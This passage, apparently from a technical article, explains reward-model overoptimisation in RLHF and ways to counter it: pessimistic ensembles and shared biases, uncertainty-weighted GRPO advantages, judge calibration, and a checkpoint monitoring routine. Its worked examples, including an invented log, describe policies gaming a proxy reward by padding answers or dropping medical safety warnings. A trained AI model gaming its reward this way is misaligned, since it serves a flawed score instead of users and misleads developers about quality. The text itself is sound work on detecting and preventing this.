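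If all five members give an answer a score of 2, every rule gives it 2. If four members give another answer 1 and the fifth gives it 7, its mean is 2.2, so the mean ranks it above the first answer. Its minimum is 1, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the third rule gives it −0.7, so both pessimistic rules rank it below the first answer.

The researchers trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. With noisy labels, best-of-n sampling against the models' mean score still overoptimised, while neither pessimistic rule did, even with 12,500 samples. Final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models. In PPO, pessimism alone reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, eliminated it without a notable loss in performance.

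An ensemble of full reward models takes a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead used one shared network with three output layers and took the minimum of their scores. In PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, this reached about the same gold score as three full reward models.

These results are good evidence against errors that vary with the random seed. They say little about an error that all members learned from the same data. Suppose member $i$ scores a response in group $g$ as $R_i = r^* + b_g + e_i$, where the bias $b_g$ is common to all members. Then

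$$R_{\mathrm{min}} = r^* + b_g + \min_i e_i,$$

and the variance between members depends only on the $e_i$. The bias passes through all three rules untouched. As Coste and colleagues point out, the minimum protects against overestimates only if at least one member doesn't overestimate. Even reward models from different developers may share a bias, as the preference for standard English responses in all 17 of Mire and colleagues' reward models suggests.

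A formula in Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, shows how quickly shared errors erode the benefit. Each of $m$ models gives evidence for the right answer to a yes-or-no question, normally distributed with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, and any two models have a correlation of $\rho$. The best combination is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\rho(m-1))}}\right),$$

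where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=1$, one model is right 84% of the time and five independent models 99%. If the correlation is 0.8, five models are right 86% of the time, and no number of models gets beyond 87%. Members with different training data, raters or base models should help more than extra seeds. Ahmed and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when members differ from pretraining onwards.

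Pessimistic scoring can also penalise good answers merely for being rare, because ensemble members tend to disagree about unfamiliar responses.

Prompt offsets also cause a problem, because each member's offsets are arbitrary. If one member scores all coding answers 3 points lower than the others, the minimum nearly always comes from that member, and the ensemble works like a single reward model on coding. Developers can avoid this by centring each member's scores on the same reference responses before combining them.

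### Uncertainty-weighted updates

A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Pan and colleagues train one to predict several quantiles of the rating that a response would receive. They then use held-out ratings to find how wide an interval must be to contain the rating 90% of the time. A wide interval marks an unreliable score, and GRPO gives that response a smaller advantage:

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{n,i}^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_s}.$$

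Here $r_i$ is the score, $\mu$ is the mean of the prompt's scores, and $\sigma_{n,i}^2$ is the noise variance implied by the interval. The signal variance $\sigma_s^2$ is the observed variance of the scores minus their average noise variance, or a small constant if that difference is negative.

This reduces the influence that ordinary GRPO gives to prompts where the reward differences between responses are mostly noise. If all responses to a prompt are equally noisy, the formula multiplies the usual advantages by the square root of the signal's share of the variance. This factor is 0.96 when noise makes up 8% of the variance and 0.32 when it makes up 90%.

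The method works less well in the researchers' earlier example, in which a padded answer scored 20 and a good one 8. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three, the padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the padded answer still counts fully towards the mean. The published formula also divides the interval's full width by the normal quantile. It should divide half the width, so its estimate of the noise variance is four times too large. With this error, the estimated noise variance in the example would exceed the observed variance, and all four answers would have almost no influence on the policy.

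The experiments Pan and colleagues report don't include policy training, although they claim less reward hacking in their abstract. They measured how well the reward model predicted ratings on the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals. It explained 0.543 of the variance on HelpSteer, compared with 0.527 for the best alternative, and 0.985 on a safety dataset, compared with 0.955. These results show that the intervals help to identify reliable scores on familiar data, but they are not yet evidence that the weighting protects a policy from reward hacking.

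This method can also miss error in one group. An interval with 90% coverage overall might cover 92% of ratings in most groups but only 72% in a group that makes up a tenth of the data. If the raters themselves favour bullet points, the score can be wrong even when the interval is narrow. The held-out ratings come from the training distribution, so the intervals may also be too narrow for new kinds of response that the policy produces.

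### Calibration on the policy's own outputs

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured whether a reward model stays calibrated while a policy trains against it. They turned a language model with about 27 billion parameters into a judge that estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, then froze it and used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. A program checked each of the 25,600 answers the policy produced during training, but the policy never received the results.

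On these answers, the judge had an expected calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same model but took its probabilities directly from the next-word predictions. The better-calibrated judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout, and there was no sign that the policy was exploiting the judge.

The benefit for the policy was smaller. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, changed as follows:

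| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random reward | 72.8% |
| Comparison judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | 76.9% |

The 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be due to chance (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). Agnihotri and Kapoor explain that in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge had nothing useful to rank. In groups with exactly one correct answer, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the comparison judge. GRPO also uses only the differences between scores within a group, so a judge gains no advantage from getting their overall level right.

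The judge was again well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on some groups of problems. On the full set, it was slightly too cautious. When the researchers trained only on 1,758 hard problems, it was overconfident, with an average probability of 0.28 and a true accuracy of 0.17. On programming tasks, before calibration, only 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9 were correct. Recalibrating with 100 labelled programs cut the calibration error on these tasks from 0.142 to 0.090, so a few labels from the affected group can reduce the error substantially.

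The study is encouraging but narrow. It covers one 100-step training run per reward, with a small policy and a much larger judge built by the researchers' own company. All the training was on mathematics, where checking every answer costs almost nothing. For most uses of a reward model, developers have to pay for labels and choose carefully what to label.

### A monitoring routine

Before training starts, developers should fix the groups, the margins of error and the actions that will follow. At each checkpoint, they then do the following:

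1. Sample the current policy's responses to a fixed set of held-out prompts, with the same number from each group of prompts, however rare the group is.
2. Obtain labels from people or programs that play no part in the training reward.
3. Record the average proxy reward, the average true reward and the gap between them in each group.
4. Record the share of each kind of response, such as bulleted answers or refusals.
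5. For some prompts, label several responses, including the one with the highest score.

Developers first need to put the reward model's scores on the same scale as the labels, using the starting policy's responses. They should then track how much the gap between scores and labels has changed since the start of training. Offsets that depend only on the prompt cancel out of that change because the prompts stay the same.

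The labels in the last step can reveal a problem before true reward falls. If the covariance between true and proxy reward among responses to the same prompt drops to zero when averaged over a group's prompts, the policy has probably gained all it can from this reward model for that group.

| Observation in any group | Action |
|---|---|
| The gap has grown by more than the margin of error, or one kind of response has doubled its share | Relabel: collect more labels on the high-scoring responses of that kind |
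| True reward has fallen by more than the margin of error since an earlier checkpoint | Stop, and return to the earlier checkpoint |
| The new labels show that the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt wrongly | Retrain the reward model on them before resuming |

The following invented log shows average proxy and true reward on a scale from 1 to 5, based on 200 labels per group at each checkpoint.

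| Invented log | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts: proxy / true | 3.03 / 3.03 | 3.41 / 3.33 | 3.71 / 3.51 |
| Coding, 60% of prompts | 3.0 / 3.0 | 3.4 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 3.7 |
| General, 30% | 3.1 / 3.1 | 3.4 / 3.3 | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Medical, 10% | 3.0 / 3.0 | 3.5 / 3.0 | 4.1 / 2.4 |
| Medical answers without a safety warning | 10% | 30% | 70% |

On medical prompts, the gap is 0.5 points at the second checkpoint and 1.7 at the third, by which point true reward has fallen below its starting level. The averages across all prompts don't show this problem. Average true reward rises at every checkpoint, and the average gap is only 0.2 points even at the third.

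If individual errors have a standard deviation of about one point, 200 labels give a margin of error of about 0.2 points for a change between two checkpoints. The medical gap at the second checkpoint is well outside that margin. A random sample of 200 prompts would have included only about 20 medical ones, which gives a margin of about 0.6 points, so the team could have missed the change.

The team should therefore relabel at the second checkpoint, because the gap has grown and the share of answers without a warning has tripled. If the team labels several answers to each medical question and finds that the reward model prefers those without warnings, it should retrain the reward model then. If it waits until the third checkpoint, it has to stop and go back to the second, where medical answers were still as good as at the start.

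Before resuming training, the team should test the new reward model on the third checkpoint's answers too, since those answers exploited the old one. The team also has to keep logging the other groups, because correcting the preference for answers without warnings may push the policy towards another feature that the reward model overscores.
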